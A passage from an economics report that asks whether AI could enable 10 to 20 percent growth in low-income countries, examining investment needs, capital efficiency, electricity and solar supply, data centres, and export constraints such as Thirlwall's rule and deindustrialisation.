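Trials that give AI to existing shopkeepers can't count the businesses that other people might start with its help, and this may be their biggest omission. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) studies new businesses in China, which is richer than the economies this report covers, using registration records for more than 12.8 million new companies. After ChatGPT's release, more new firms appeared in areas that already had strong AI skills. The increase came entirely from small firms and first-time founders, and the new firms tended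 to have fewer shareholders and smaller management teams. New firms might have increased faster in those areas anyway, and a registration doesn't show whether a firm survives or produces much. If the effect is real, AI lets people start companies with less money and experience, but mainly in places where AI skills are already common.

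## Capital, electricity and the speed of building

The businesses that AI helps people start will need premises, equipment and power, which somebody has to pay for and build. In the growth-accounting example, capital contributed 8 of Amodei's 20 percentage points of growth, but only because the capital stock also grew by 20 percent a year. Few countries have invested enough to expand their capital stock at half that rate.

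### How much investment fast growth takes

Rearranging the machine-growth formula gives the investment a country needs for its capital to keep up with its output:

investment share of GDP = (growth + depreciation) × capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio (1 ÷ q in the earlier formula) is the value of a country's capital divided by its annual GDP. With a ratio of 2.5 and 5 percent depreciation, a country must invest (10 + 5) × 2.5, or 37.5 percent of GDP, to grow 10 percent a year. To grow 20 percent, it must invest 62.5 percent.

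The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* forecasts 5.4 percent growth for low-income countries in 2026, which by the formula requires investment of 26 percent of GDP. These countries saved about 22 percent of GDP in 2019, according to World Bank data in IndexMundi's *Low income*, so foreigners would have to finance the rest. China's investment peaked at 46.6 percent of GDP in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*. That was more than enough for 10 percent growth, but 16 percentage points short of what 20 percent growth would require.

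Some poorer economies already invest about as much as 10 percent growth requires. The table uses approximate official growth rates and investment shares from Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, which republishes World Bank data.

| Country | Investment, share of GDP | Growth if the ratio were 2.5 | Actual growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 39.8% | 10.9% | about 5.5% |
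| Senegal | 37.5% | 10.0% | about 6% |
| Benin | 35.1% | 9.0% | about 7.5% |
| India | 32.9% | 8.2% | about 6.5% |
| China | 40.6% | 11.2% | about 5% |

All five grew more slowly than the formula suggests, because the ratio rises above 2.5 when productivity and skills lag behind investment. Tanzania's figures imply a ratio of about 3.8, so 10 percent growth would require investing 57 percent of GDP. Some of its largest projects are also too new to have added much to output. Senegal borrowed to finance much of its investment, and in 2025 its auditors found that the previous government had hidden a large part of its debt.

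Investment usually rises slowly as a share of GDP, even in booms. The World Bank's *Falling Graduation Prospects* (2025) identifies 26 growth accelerations since 1990 that began in low-income countries. They lasted almost 16 years on average, and income per person typically grew by close to 7 percent a year, so total GDP growth was often near double digits. During these accelerations, the investment share rose by about half a percentage point a year. At that pace, a country that invests 25 percent of GDP would need 25 years to reach 37.5 percent and 75 years to reach 62.5 percent.

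These countries grew fast long before their investment had risen much, which suggests that their capital-output ratios were below 2.5. Peace or reform may have brought idle farms and factories back into use. Several also benefited from high commodity prices.

### Getting more from each dollar of capital

AI could make fast growth cheaper by lowering the ratio. The table shows how much investment growth would take at different ratios.

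| Capital-output ratio | Investment for 10% growth | Investment for 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 45% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 25% |

The ratio would have to fall below 1.9 for 20 percent growth to fit within China's peak investment share, and below 0.9 to fit within what low-income countries save.

One way to lower the ratio of capital to output is to use existing capital better. AI can schedule lorries so that fewer return empty, predict when a machine will break down, or help a factory run a second shift. Suppose this let a country produce 20 percent more from the same capital after ten years. Its economy could then grow by 20 percent a year over the decade with the capital stock growing by only about 18 percent a year, and the required investment would fall from 57 percent of GDP at the start of the decade to 48 percent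 at the end. This assumption is optimistic, since AI would have to beat the consultants' results in the Mumbai textile plants across the whole economy.

The other way is to make new capital cheaper. AI can already do much of the design and planning, but cement, steel, machinery and site labour make up most of the cost of a road or power station. If design and management were 15 percent of the cost and AI did them for free, the investment needed for 20 percent growth would fall from 62.5 to 53 percent of GDP.

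Better design could save more than the designers' fees. Gurara, Kpodar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capacity to Absorb Public Investment*, cite reviews of public works in Ethiopia, where the average cost overrun reached 76 percent in 2016. In about 92 percent of the projects that ran over, the design was incomplete or had changed. Keeping a project with the average overrun to its budget would cut its final cost by 43 percent. But some budgets were probably too low from the start, and for those projects a complete design would only have revealed the true cost sooner.

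If AI improved the use of capital by 20 percent and cut building costs by 20 percent, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. Growth of 10 percent would then require investing 25 percent of GDP, which many poor countries already do, and 20 percent growth would require 42 percent. So AI could plausibly remove much of the investment barrier to 10 percent growth. But for 20 percent growth, poor countries would still have to invest about as large a share of GDP as China does, while saving half as much.

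### Why money does not simply flow in

Foreign money could fill the gap, and theory suggests that it should. Capital is scarce in poor countries, so an extra machine should earn more there than in a rich one. Robert Lucas tested this idea in *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (1990), using a simple relationship:

ratio of returns = (ratio of output per worker)^((1 − capital share) ÷ capital share)

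An American worker produced about 15 times as much as an Indian one. With a capital share of 0.4, an extra dollar of capital should have earned about 58 times (15^1.5) as much in India as in the United States. Nearly all new investment should have gone to India and countries like it, but it didn't. Economists call this the Lucas paradox.

Lucas's first explanation was a difference in skill. If one American worker has the skill of five Indian workers, the gap in output per unit of skill is only threefold, and the ratio of returns falls from 58 to about 5. In *The Marginal Product of Capital* (2007), Francesco Caselli and James Feyrer excluded income from land and natural resources, and allowed for the higher price of machines relative to other goods in poor countries. After these adjustments, the return on capital was about 7 percent in poor countries and 8 percent in rich ones, so investors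 had little to gain by moving their money.

Others put more weight on risk. Laura Alfaro, Sebnem Kalemli-Ozcan and Vadym Volosovych found in 2008 that institutional quality best explained where capital had gone since 1970. They estimated that foreign investment in Peru would quadruple if its institutions were as good as Australia's.

AI would matter most if Caselli and Feyrer are right. It would raise returns by supplying missing skills or by making machines cheaper and more productive, which should attract investment. It would do much less to attract investors who fear that the government will seize a factory or that the currency will collapse. Higher productivity also may not bring in more foreign capital. In *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2013), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Olivier Jeanne found that countries with faster productivity growth had tended to receive less of it.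 South Korea paid for most of its boom from its own saving.

Governments in the poorest countries have little room to borrow. No low-income country is at low risk of debt distress, according to the World Bank (2026), and borrowing costs for developing economies have risen. Fast growth would ease the problem. During past growth accelerations in today's low-income countries, government debt fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points of GDP a year, while in other years it rose slightly. But lenders have to be convinced that fast growth is coming before it starts. In the 2000s, debt relief helped Ethiopia and Rwanda overcome this problem.

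Aid is also shrinking. It had already fallen to a 21-year low by the time of a 2024 World Bank study (Class FM, *Global aid to 26 low-income economies falls to 21-year low*). The United States closed its aid agency in 2025, and *Low-income countries* (Palombo, 2026) describes a further recent drop.

By some estimates, low-income countries would have to invest an extra 8 percent of GDP a year just to meet their development and climate goals for 2030. The World Bank's *Poorest economies face toughest conditions in two decades* (2024) says this would mean raising investment "at a history-making pace". Growing at 10 percent a year would require an even larger increase. By the formula, these countries need to invest 26 percent of GDP to sustain their present growth, and they would need about 11.5 percentage points more to reach 10 percent.

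Meanwhile, investors are putting their money into data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to company plans reported by Fortune in October. Foreign direct investment in all low-income countries has been roughly $20 billion a year, which the four companies would spend in ten days at the top of that range. Their planned spending for the year is comparable with the annual output of all 26 low-income countries, which together produce less than 1 percent of the world's GDP.

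Most of that $740 billion would never have gone to Malawi or Chad, so the comparison exaggerates how much investment they lose to AI. AI is more likely to harm them indirectly. Heavy borrowing for data centres can raise interest rates everywhere, and data centres compete with African utilities for transformers and gas turbines, which already have waiting lists of several years. Some poor countries gain from the boom because they export the copper, cobalt and other minerals it uses.

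### How much a government can build well

Even a country with unlimited money could not spend it all well at once. For public spending and aid, absorptive capacity means how much extra money a country can use before waste rises sharply, rather than the ability to use technology, as in an earlier section. *Aid absorption* describes the limit as the point where aid brings diminishing returns.

Roads provide the most direct evidence. Gurara and colleagues compared the cost of 3,322 road projects contracted between 1984 and 2008 in 99 developing countries. Costs per kilometre began to rise once public investment passed about 10 percent of GDP, or 7 percent in countries that managed investment badly. During investment booms that took public investment from 8 to 15 percent of GDP, costs rose by 38 percent in the countries that managed investment worst, compared with 3 percent in better-managed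 countries.

If all public works rose in price by the same amount, a badly managed country that nearly doubled its spending in this way would get only 36 percent more built. Each extra dollar would buy about 41 cents' worth of construction at the old prices, compared with 94 cents' worth in a better-managed country.

Ten percent growth would push many countries past these thresholds. If the government does a third of all investing, total investment of 37.5 percent of GDP would include public investment of 12.5 percent of GDP, and total investment of 62.5 percent would include about 21 percent.

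Building faster also seems to make individual projects a little less successful. *Too much and too fast?* (Presbitero, 2016) studied World Bank projects approved in 80 countries between 1970 and 2007. Projects carried out while public investment was rising quickly were less likely to succeed, but the effect was relatively small, especially in poor countries with little capital. Delays are common in any case. *Delays in Public Investment Projects* reports that almost 60 percent of World Bank investment projects ran at least a year behind schedule.

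Large infrastructure drives have had a disappointing effect on national growth in low-income countries. *Public Investment as an Engine of Growth* (Warner, 2014) examined long-lasting drives of this kind and found that spending and growth were only weakly linked, and only within the same year. We would expect this pattern if construction itself added to GDP but the finished roads and dams added little.

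Berg, Buffie and colleagues (2015) argue in *Some misconceptions about public investment efficiency and growth* that badly run countries need not wait until they can invest well. Suppose two governments each spend $100 million a year on roads, and one has always wasted half. That country has half as many roads, so each new kilometre adds about twice as much to output. An extra $100 million builds only half as many kilometres there, so it raises output by about the same amount in both countries.

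The result holds exactly only in a standard model of production, but some data also support it. VoxEU's *Public investment efficiency and growth* compares 54 developing countries and finds no significant link between how well they manage public investment and how much that investment raises output.

Recent evidence on individual projects is even more favourable. In *Learning at Scale*, Lall, Su and Vagliasindi (2026) calculated returns for 2,500 infrastructure projects financed by the World Bank over six decades. The average was 24 percent a year and the median 18.5 percent, and returns were higher in countries with weak institutions. The Bank tended to send its best project leaders to the most difficult countries, where good work by the Bank was associated with returns about 12 percentage points higher. But these projects had outside supervision that most public works lack.

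The argument that waste and scarcity cancel out applies to a country that has always been wasteful, not to one that becomes more wasteful by building too fast. Berg and colleagues accept that investment surges could do real harm if they overwhelm the administration, and an AI boom of 20 percent a year would be an extreme one. They also point out that becoming more efficient raises growth. If a government that now gets 50 cents of road for each dollar could get 75, the same budget would build 50 percent more road. AI could help by checking designs and bids and monitoring contractors, wherever officials wanted the checks.

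Ethiopia shows that an economy can boom despite wasteful public investment. Its public investment rose from about 5 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to 11 percent in 2010 and 16 percent in 2016. The average cost overrun on public projects was already 58 percent in 2010, in the middle of the country's decade of double-digit growth. The spending had consequences later, when Ethiopia ran short of foreign currency and defaulted on a bond in 2023.

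### Doubling the power supply every four years

A country can import machines, but it has to produce or distribute most of its electricity at home. If electricity use grows as fast as GDP, supply has to double every 7.3 years at 10 percent growth and every 3.8 years at 20 percent. After a decade, the country would need 2.6 times as much electricity as at the start in the first case and 6.2 times as much in the second.

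China's electricity output grew fastest between 2002 and 2007, at almost 15 percent a year, while GDP grew by about 12 percent a year. Over the whole decade from 2000, electricity output grew by 12 percent a year. China therefore built more than fast enough to support 10 percent GDP growth, but never fast enough to sustain 20 percent GDP growth.

Small countries can double their generating capacity with a single project. Tanzania did so between 2023 and 2025 with the Julius Nyerere dam, which took about six years to build. Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam, which opened in 2025, took 14 years. At 20 percent growth, a country would need to double its capacity again in less than four years, and would have to add twice as much as it did the first time.

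More than 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, according to the International Energy Agency figure in IntelliNews' *World Bank, AfDB joint initiative Mission 300 connects 50mn people*. Outside South Africa, the region uses roughly 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person a year, about as much as one efficient refrigerator, compared with about 7,000 kWh in China.

The assumption that electricity use grows only as fast as GDP may be too optimistic. Under that assumption, ten years of 20 percent total growth would bring the region's electricity use to just under 1,000 kWh per person. Mexico, where income per person is about the same as China's at market exchange rates, uses roughly 2,500 kWh. Reaching Mexico's level in ten years would require use per person to grow by 29 percent a year. An economy built on services would need less electricity than one built on factories,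 but few countries have become as rich as Mexico on 1,000 kWh per person.

### What Mission 300 has achieved

The largest effort to close the gap is Mission 300, which the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched in 2024 to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. In June 2026 the number of people connected passed 50 million, across 40 countries, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). The pace of connections had nearly doubled since the program began. Tanzania connected 7.5 million people, at five times its earlier annual pace, and private companies led the work that reached more than 4.5 million Nigerians.

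Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026) explains that the count starts in July 2023 and includes projects approved before Mission 300 existed. The programme therefore didn't cause all of these connections. Fifty million people in three years is about 1.4 million a month. Reaching the target would now take about 4.6 million a month, while the region's population grows by about 2.5 million a month. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Mission 300 measuring progress and opportunities* forecasts a sharp rise in connections by 2028, when recently approved projects start operating.

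Africa Confidential's *Electricity drive confronts financing gap* (2026) argues that the programme favours governments lenders already trust over those whose people most lack electricity. Donors had pledged more than $50 billion by July, but money alone doesn't fix unpaid bills, currency risk or electricity prices that politicians hold down. A 2016 World Bank study of 39 African countries found that the power sector covered its full costs in only two, Uganda and Seychelles.

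A boom would also need more electricity than newly connected homes use. If all 300 million people used 100 kWh a year each, a generous assumption for newly connected households, they would use 30 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh). Sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa now uses about 240 TWh, so growth of 20 percent would require an extra 48 TWh in the first year alone. A trial in rural Kenya by Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram (2020) found little economic benefit for newly connected households in the first few years. Firms have more to gain from a reliable supply. Hunt Allcott, Allan Collard-Wexler and Stephen O'Connell (2016) estimated that power shortages cut the revenue of Indian factories by 5 to 10 percent.

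### Solar panels and batteries

Solar power is the best reason to think that poor countries could build faster than China did. A company can put panels on its roof within weeks and doesn't have to wait for the grid. Pakistan, a lower-middle-income country, imported about 17 gigawatts (GW) of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of its existing generating capacity. Households, farmers and factory owners bought most of them to get cheaper and more reliable power, without any national plan.

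Africa may be following. Ember, an energy think tank, found that African countries other than South Africa imported about 11 GW of Chinese solar panels in the year to June 2025, three times as much as two years earlier and enough to generate around 18 TWh a year. If all the panels had gone to sub-Saharan Africa, electricity supply there would have grown by 7 percent, so three times as many would roughly match 20 percent growth for a year.

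The cost looks manageable too. Supplying 48 TWh takes about 30 GW of solar panels. At $700 per kW, about the world average in 2024, installing them would cost $21 billion. Storing half of each day's output for the night takes about 66 GWh of batteries, which would cost another $8 billion at Ember's 2025 estimate of $125 per kWh. The total is just under $30 billion, or about 2 percent of the region's GDP outside South Africa. Power lines and backup for cloudy weeks would make the bill much higher, but it would still be a small part of the 62.5 percent of GDP that 20 percent growth would take.

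Interest rates matter more for solar than for gas or diesel, because the owner of a solar plant pays almost the whole cost at the start. If a developer borrows at 5 percent for 25 years, power from the panels costs about 3.2 cents per kWh before storage and maintenance. At 15 percent, a realistic rate in many African countries, the same power costs 6.9 cents. Expensive borrowing therefore makes the electricity shortage worse.

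Solar also makes it less risky to misjudge demand, because buyers can add panels and batteries in small units as demand grows. A government that expects 20 percent growth and instead orders a power station that takes five years to build has to plan for two and a half times today's demand. If growth turns out to be 5 percent, almost half of the capacity will stand idle, and the country may have to pay for it anyway. Ghana had a similar problem after it responded to years of blackouts by signing long contracts for new plants. By 2019 it was paying about $500 million a year for power it didn't use.

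AI can help grids deliver more electricity by predicting faults and detecting theft. If it cut a network's losses from 20 to 10 percent of the power it carries, customers would get 12.5 percent more electricity from the same power stations. That would be worthwhile, but at 20 percent annual growth, demand would use up the gain in less than eight months.

On these figures, generating enough power seems feasible at 10 percent growth and perhaps even at 20, at least where private buyers can import solar panels freely. Heavy industry is harder to supply, because a steelworks or cement plant needs large amounts of power day and night, which usually requires a strong grid and a utility that pays its bills.

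### Whether poor countries need their own data centres

AI itself need not add to this demand, because most of the computing can happen abroad. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025, the World Bank reports, but people there can still use the leading models. Using a data centre in Europe rather than one nearby adds a fraction of a second to the response time for a user in Kampala. Where internet connections are poor, small models that run on a phone or an ordinary computer can do some jobs, such as identifying crop diseases.

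A large local data centre could even make the power shortage worse. One that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses about 0.9 TWh a year, close to Rwanda's total consumption. In 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 1 gigawatt. At that size it would draw power equal to more than two-fifths of Kenya's current peak demand.

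Countries have some good reasons to build data centres locally. The law may require hospitals and tax offices to keep their data in the country, and a local facility keeps working when an undersea cable breaks. A modest data centre can usually meet these needs. Local ownership gives less protection against a foreign supplier withdrawing access, because the chips and the best models would still come from abroad.

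Amodei's proposal to build data centres in Africa makes more sense as a way to export computing. A country with cheap geothermal, hydro or solar power could use it to sell computing to AI companies, and a large customer that pays on time can help finance a power station that also serves the public. But most of the investment would go on imported chips that lose their value within several years, and a data centre employs few people once it is running. The country would gain mainly from taxes, electricity payments and any new power capacity it kept.

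## Finding buyers for the extra output

A country that sold computing power abroad would earn foreign currency to pay for its imports. Most of the economies that grew quickly for decades without oil or minerals earned their foreign currency by exporting manufactured goods. South Korea's exports rose from $33 million in 1960 to $10 billion in 1977, or about 40 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

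Exports mattered partly because poor countries' home markets are small. A shoe factory in Malawi that doubles its output every three years soon runs out of local customers who can afford another pair. The world market is so large that the factory can sell its growing output there for years without pushing down the price.

Fast growers also needed foreign currency for machines. In the earlier example, a country growing 10 percent a year had to invest 37.5 percent of its GDP. If it spends a third of that on imported equipment, it needs foreign currency worth 12.5 percent of GDP every year for machines alone. Export factories also hired large numbers of former farm workers with little schooling, who produced far more there than they had on the land.

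### The balance-of-payments rule

In 1979, the economist A. P. Thirlwall turned the need for foreign currency into a rule for how fast a country can grow:

sustainable growth = export growth ÷ income elasticity of imports

Thirlwall (2011) explains in *Balance of Payments Constrained Growth Models* that lenders won't finance ever-growing trade deficits, so export earnings must eventually grow as fast as spending on imports. If export and import prices move together, import spending grows at the rate of income growth multiplied by the income elasticity of imports, which is the percentage by which imports rise when national income rises by 1 percent. The highest growth rate a country can sustain is therefore its export growth divided by that elasticity. Thirlwall also argues that in many poor countries, foreign currency is scarcer than saving.

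With an elasticity of 1.5, an economy growing 10 percent a year needs its exports to grow 15 percent a year, which makes them four times as large after a decade. If the economy grows 20 percent a year, its exports need to grow 30 percent a year, or almost 14-fold over the decade.

A country can break the rule for a while if foreigners lend or give it the difference. Ethiopia did so in the years before its default. By 2016, its exports had fallen below a tenth of GDP.

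The main criticism is that the rule may be true by arithmetic. Suppose a researcher calculates the elasticity by dividing a country's import growth by its income growth. If exports and imports grew at the same rate, dividing export growth by that elasticity gives back the income growth. McCombie (2011), who once made this criticism himself, replies in *Criticisms and defences of the balance-of-payments constrained growth model* that researchers estimate the elasticity separately and allow for changes in prices, which usually matter little. *Thirlwall’s law is not a tautology* finds that some tests of the rule are close to circular with US data, but not with Mexican data.

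Paul Krugman raised a deeper objection in 1989, that the rule may have cause and effect backwards. In the early post-war decades, Japan's exports rose by 3.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in world income, while Britain's rose by only 1 percent. Thirlwall's followers say strong exports let Japan grow fast, whereas Krugman thought fast growth produced new goods, which foreigners then bought. McCombie answers that Krugman's explanation is implausible for a country that depends on coffee, because growing more coffee doesn't make foreigners want more of it as they get richer.

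Both are probably right about different countries. If AI helped Vietnam's factories make better electronics, exports would probably increase. If it raised output in a country that sells copper and coffee, incomes and imports could rise much faster than exports, and the boom would end in a currency crisis unless the country found something new to export.

### Fewer jobs in factories

Countries looking for something new to sell have usually turned to manufactured goods, but factories now employ a smaller share of workers than they did in earlier industrialisers. Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2015) covers 42 countries from around 1950 to 2012. After adjusting for income and population, he found that manufacturing's share of jobs was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. Since 1990, that share has peaked when incomes were only about a third as high as at earlier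 peaks. Britain, Sweden and other Western European countries peaked at about $14,000 per person in 1990 dollars, while India and many African countries seem to have peaked at about $700.

Asia largely escaped this trend, and countries that mainly export manufactured goods lost fewer factory jobs than others. Rodrik therefore blames trade more than technology for the decline in developing countries. When they opened their markets, their factories had to compete at world prices, which were falling because factories elsewhere were becoming more productive. In his model, a small country's factories employ a growing share of its workers only if:

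productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth elsewhere > yearly fall in the relative price of manufactured goods

If AI and robots made manufactured goods 3 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else, a poor country's factories would have to raise productivity 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of its economy just to keep their share of workers. If AI made the country's shops and farms more productive but not its factories, that share would shrink further.

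The decline in manufacturing's share of jobs may not be permanent. In *A Manufacturing (Re)naissance?* (2023), Hagen Kruse and colleagues found that the share had risen again in much of sub-Saharan Africa, although mostly in small unregistered firms that export little. Bangladesh and Vietnam were still able to build large export industries after 1990, but their economies have typically grown by 6 or 7 percent a year, not 10.

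### Robots and relocation

Rich countries could use robots to bring production home. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that jobs grew more slowly in the parts of Mexico whose export industries competed most with US robots. But *Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) found that when industries in rich countries adopted robots, they bought more from developing countries. Robots let those industries expand, so they needed more parts and materials.

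Adidas tried to bring shoemaking home with highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States. It closed both within a few years and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia, where most of its shoes were already made.

So far, robots have hurt some exporters without causing a widespread return of factories to rich countries. But these studies end around 2015 and cover robots that repeat fixed movements, mostly in industries such as cars. Clothing is usually a poor country's first export industry, and it still depends on people because cloth bends and slips. If AI lets robots sew cheaply, the evidence from car plants will be a poor guide to what happens to clothing exporters.

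### India's software and the Philippines' call centres

Service exports from India and the Philippines are still growing, even though they should be showing early signs of harm because language models already do much of the work these countries sell abroad.

| Measure | Latest level | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| India's software services exports, year to March 2026 | $203.7 billion | 12.8% |
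| Revenue of India's ten largest listed IT firms, same year | $93.3 billion | 3.6% |
| Philippine outsourcing revenue, 2025 | about $40 billion | about 5% (forecast) |
| Philippine outsourcing jobs, 2025 | 1.9 million | 3.7% |

The Indian figures are from Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). The large IT firms' revenue equalled 72 percent of the country's software exports in the year to March 2018 and 46 percent in the latest year. This decline began more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started it. A likelier cause is that multinationals now do more of the work in their own Indian offices. Which company employs the programmers matters little for India's GDP, so total exports are a better guide than the large firms' revenue.

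AI's effect is easier to see in prices. An industry analyst quoted in Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) says AI has lowered prices and revenue for traditional work while helping firms protect their profit margins. Revenue at most large Indian IT firms grew by low single digits in July to September 2026, but the weak economy had also made clients cautious. New AI work is replacing some of the lost business. It made up 10.5 percent of Infosys's revenue that quarter, up from 8.2 percent the quarter before (Gandharv, 2026, *Infosys Q2 Earnings*). The firms also hired strongly, but they take on most of their graduates at that time of year.

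Job growth in Philippine outsourcing has slowed but not stopped. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that outsourcing jobs grew by 8.2 percent in 2023, about twice the 2025 rate. The industry association had planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). In the association's slower scenario, revenue still rises by 2.4 percent a year while employment falls slightly. In its faster scenario, revenue rises by 7.8 percent a year, about half the export growth required in the balance-of-payments example.

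The slowdown isn't clear evidence of harm from AI either. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) argues that the jobs forecast seems to have been lowered partly because the earlier target was too ambitious. It adds that firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Clients may be holding back because US politicians and regulators want to bring call centres back to the US. Job totals can also hide losses, since Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them. Ammachchi reports allegations that one US company suspended at least 1,500 people.

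If an AI assistant makes each call-centre worker 15 percent more productive, employment stays the same only if clients buy 15 percent more service. Clients did buy more while AI still needed a human worker to handle calls. When an AI agent can handle the whole call, they may not buy more from call centres in the Philippines, because they could run the agent from anywhere.

Even without that threat, these industries are too small to do what factories did. India's software exports equal about 5 percent of its GDP, and the industry employs around 1 percent of the country's workers. Rodrik points out that such services need skilled workers, while most people looking for work in poor countries are unskilled.

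### When exports buy less

A country can keep all its customers and still become poorer if the price of what it sells falls. Korinek and Stiglitz use a simple model to show how AI could cause this. A poor country has only unskilled labour, which it uses to make goods for export. Rich countries combine those goods with their capital, which includes skills, to make everything people consume:

world output = capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

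Here α is capital's share of income. The poor country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, equal what one more worker adds to output:

terms of trade = (1 − α) × output ÷ labour

Labour-saving technology raises α. Suppose it rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the world has two of the model's units of capital per worker. World output rises by 7 percent, but the poor country's terms of trade fall by 11 percent, and so does its income, because it exports everything it makes. The winners live abroad, so its government can't tax them to compensate its own people.

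This result assumes that the poor country owns no capital, that its only product is the kind of labour that machines replace, and that the world hasn't yet built many more machines. If capital were more than about six times as plentiful as labour in this example, the poor country would gain, because the rise in output would outweigh the fall in its share. Korinek and Stiglitz also show that in the long run, investors respond to higher returns by building more capital until wages rise again. In their standard case, workers end up better off than before the technology arrived, unless another input that nobody can produce, such as land or minerals, is scarce enough to absorb the gains.

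Their warning is therefore strongest for the first decade or two, the period that matters for double-digit growth. If export prices fell 3 percent a year relative to import prices, a country that needed its export earnings to grow 15 percent a year would have to increase its export volume by 18.6 percent a year.

As with the IMF's robot model, the result could reverse if AI mainly made office work cheaper. Countries that sell garments or crops would then gain.

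### How AI could bring in more buyers

AI also makes it easier for small firms to sell abroad. A furniture maker in Kenya can now use AI to produce a website, product drawings and replies to German customers for almost nothing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that when eBay introduced better automatic translation, US sellers' exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 10.9 percent, a large effect for one piece of software. But those sellers were in a rich country, and translation will bring poor countries more foreign competitors as well as more foreign customers.

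Selling digital work has become harder in some fields. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers on a large online marketplace who did the most affected kinds of work, such as writing, earned about 5 percent less a month. Many small firms in poor countries have more trouble making a good product on time and getting it through the port than finding buyers.

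Faster growth in rich countries could do more for exporters than any of these tools. The balance-of-payments rule has a second form:

sustainable growth = foreign income growth × income elasticity of exports ÷ income elasticity of imports

If both elasticities are 1.5 and foreign incomes grow by 10 percent a year, as Amodei speculated for rich countries, the exporter can also grow by 10 percent without taking customers from its competitors. For a coffee exporter with an export elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be 3.3 percent. The elasticities could change if rich countries spent their new income on things their own machines made.

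Countries with minerals that AI needs are already gaining from it. The World Bank finds that low- and middle-income countries' exports to the AI supply chain are growing, but that few firms capture the value. In a version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model that includes natural resources, automation raises the income of resource owners even when it lowers wages. AI could also help producers use fewer raw materials, so Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals. Mines employ few people, and the foreign currency they bring in can push up the exchange rate and make a country's other exports too expensive.

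### If many countries try it at once

South Korea and Taiwan were small enough for the rest of the world to absorb their exports easily. Low- and lower-middle-income countries together sell roughly 7 percent of the world's exports. The table shows how large their share would become if they all grew rapidly at the same time, assuming an import elasticity of 1.5.

| Growth in poorer economies | Their export growth | Share after ten years if other exports grow 3% a year | Share if other exports grow 10% a year |
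|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 30% | 44% | 29% |

China's share of world goods exports rose from about 4 to 10 percent between 2000 and 2010. As a result, many factory towns in the United States lost their main employers, and demands for tariffs later grew stronger. A gain of 11 points in a decade would probably meet even more resistance, unless AI was also making rich countries boom.

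The poorer economies would also import more, so they would become one another's customers. McCombie is unconvinced by the statistical evidence that export-led growth fails when many countries attempt it. The risk of failure is greatest if they all sell the same few goods. If twenty countries all exported shirts, for example, they would push down the price of shirts. They could buy from one another if they exported different goods.

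Changes in US tariffs have made exporting less certain. In 2025, the United States imposed tariffs of about 20 percent on goods from Bangladesh, Vietnam and several other garment exporters. The Supreme Court struck these down in February 2026, and the government replaced them with a temporary tariff under a different law. Congress also let the programme that gives many African goods duty-free entry lapse in September 2025, then renewed it only until the end of 2026. These short-term rules make it hard to decide where to build a garment factory, because investors need to know the tariff for the next ten years.

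A factory that faces a 20 percent US tariff has to cut its price by 17 percent to keep the cost to its American customers the same. AI would have to save the factory that much just to offset the tariff, which is a very large saving to expect. The damage is smaller when competitors face the same tariff. A country can also look for other customers, but the World Bank notes that developing countries depend heavily on a few major economies to buy their exports.

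### Growing from home services and farming

A country that can't export more could try to raise productivity in the work most of its people already do. A small home market matters less if farms, shops, clinics and builders all become more productive together, because each group can spend its higher income on what the others produce. But productivity in these industries has seldom risen fast.

Output per worker in the United States rose by nearly 4 percent a year in farming from 1956 to 2004, but by only 1.3 percent a year in services, according to Margarida Duarte and Diego Restuccia's *The Role of the Structural Transformation in Aggregate Productivity* (2010). Both sectors have at times grown faster. Justin Lin found in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) that China's crop output rose by 42 percent between 1978 and 1984, or 6 percent a year, and that nearly half of this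 came from letting families farm their own plots. Growth slowed once all the families had switched. In services, US retailers raised output per hour by roughly 4 percent a year in the late 1990s, when chains such as Walmart reorganised how shops bought and moved their stock.

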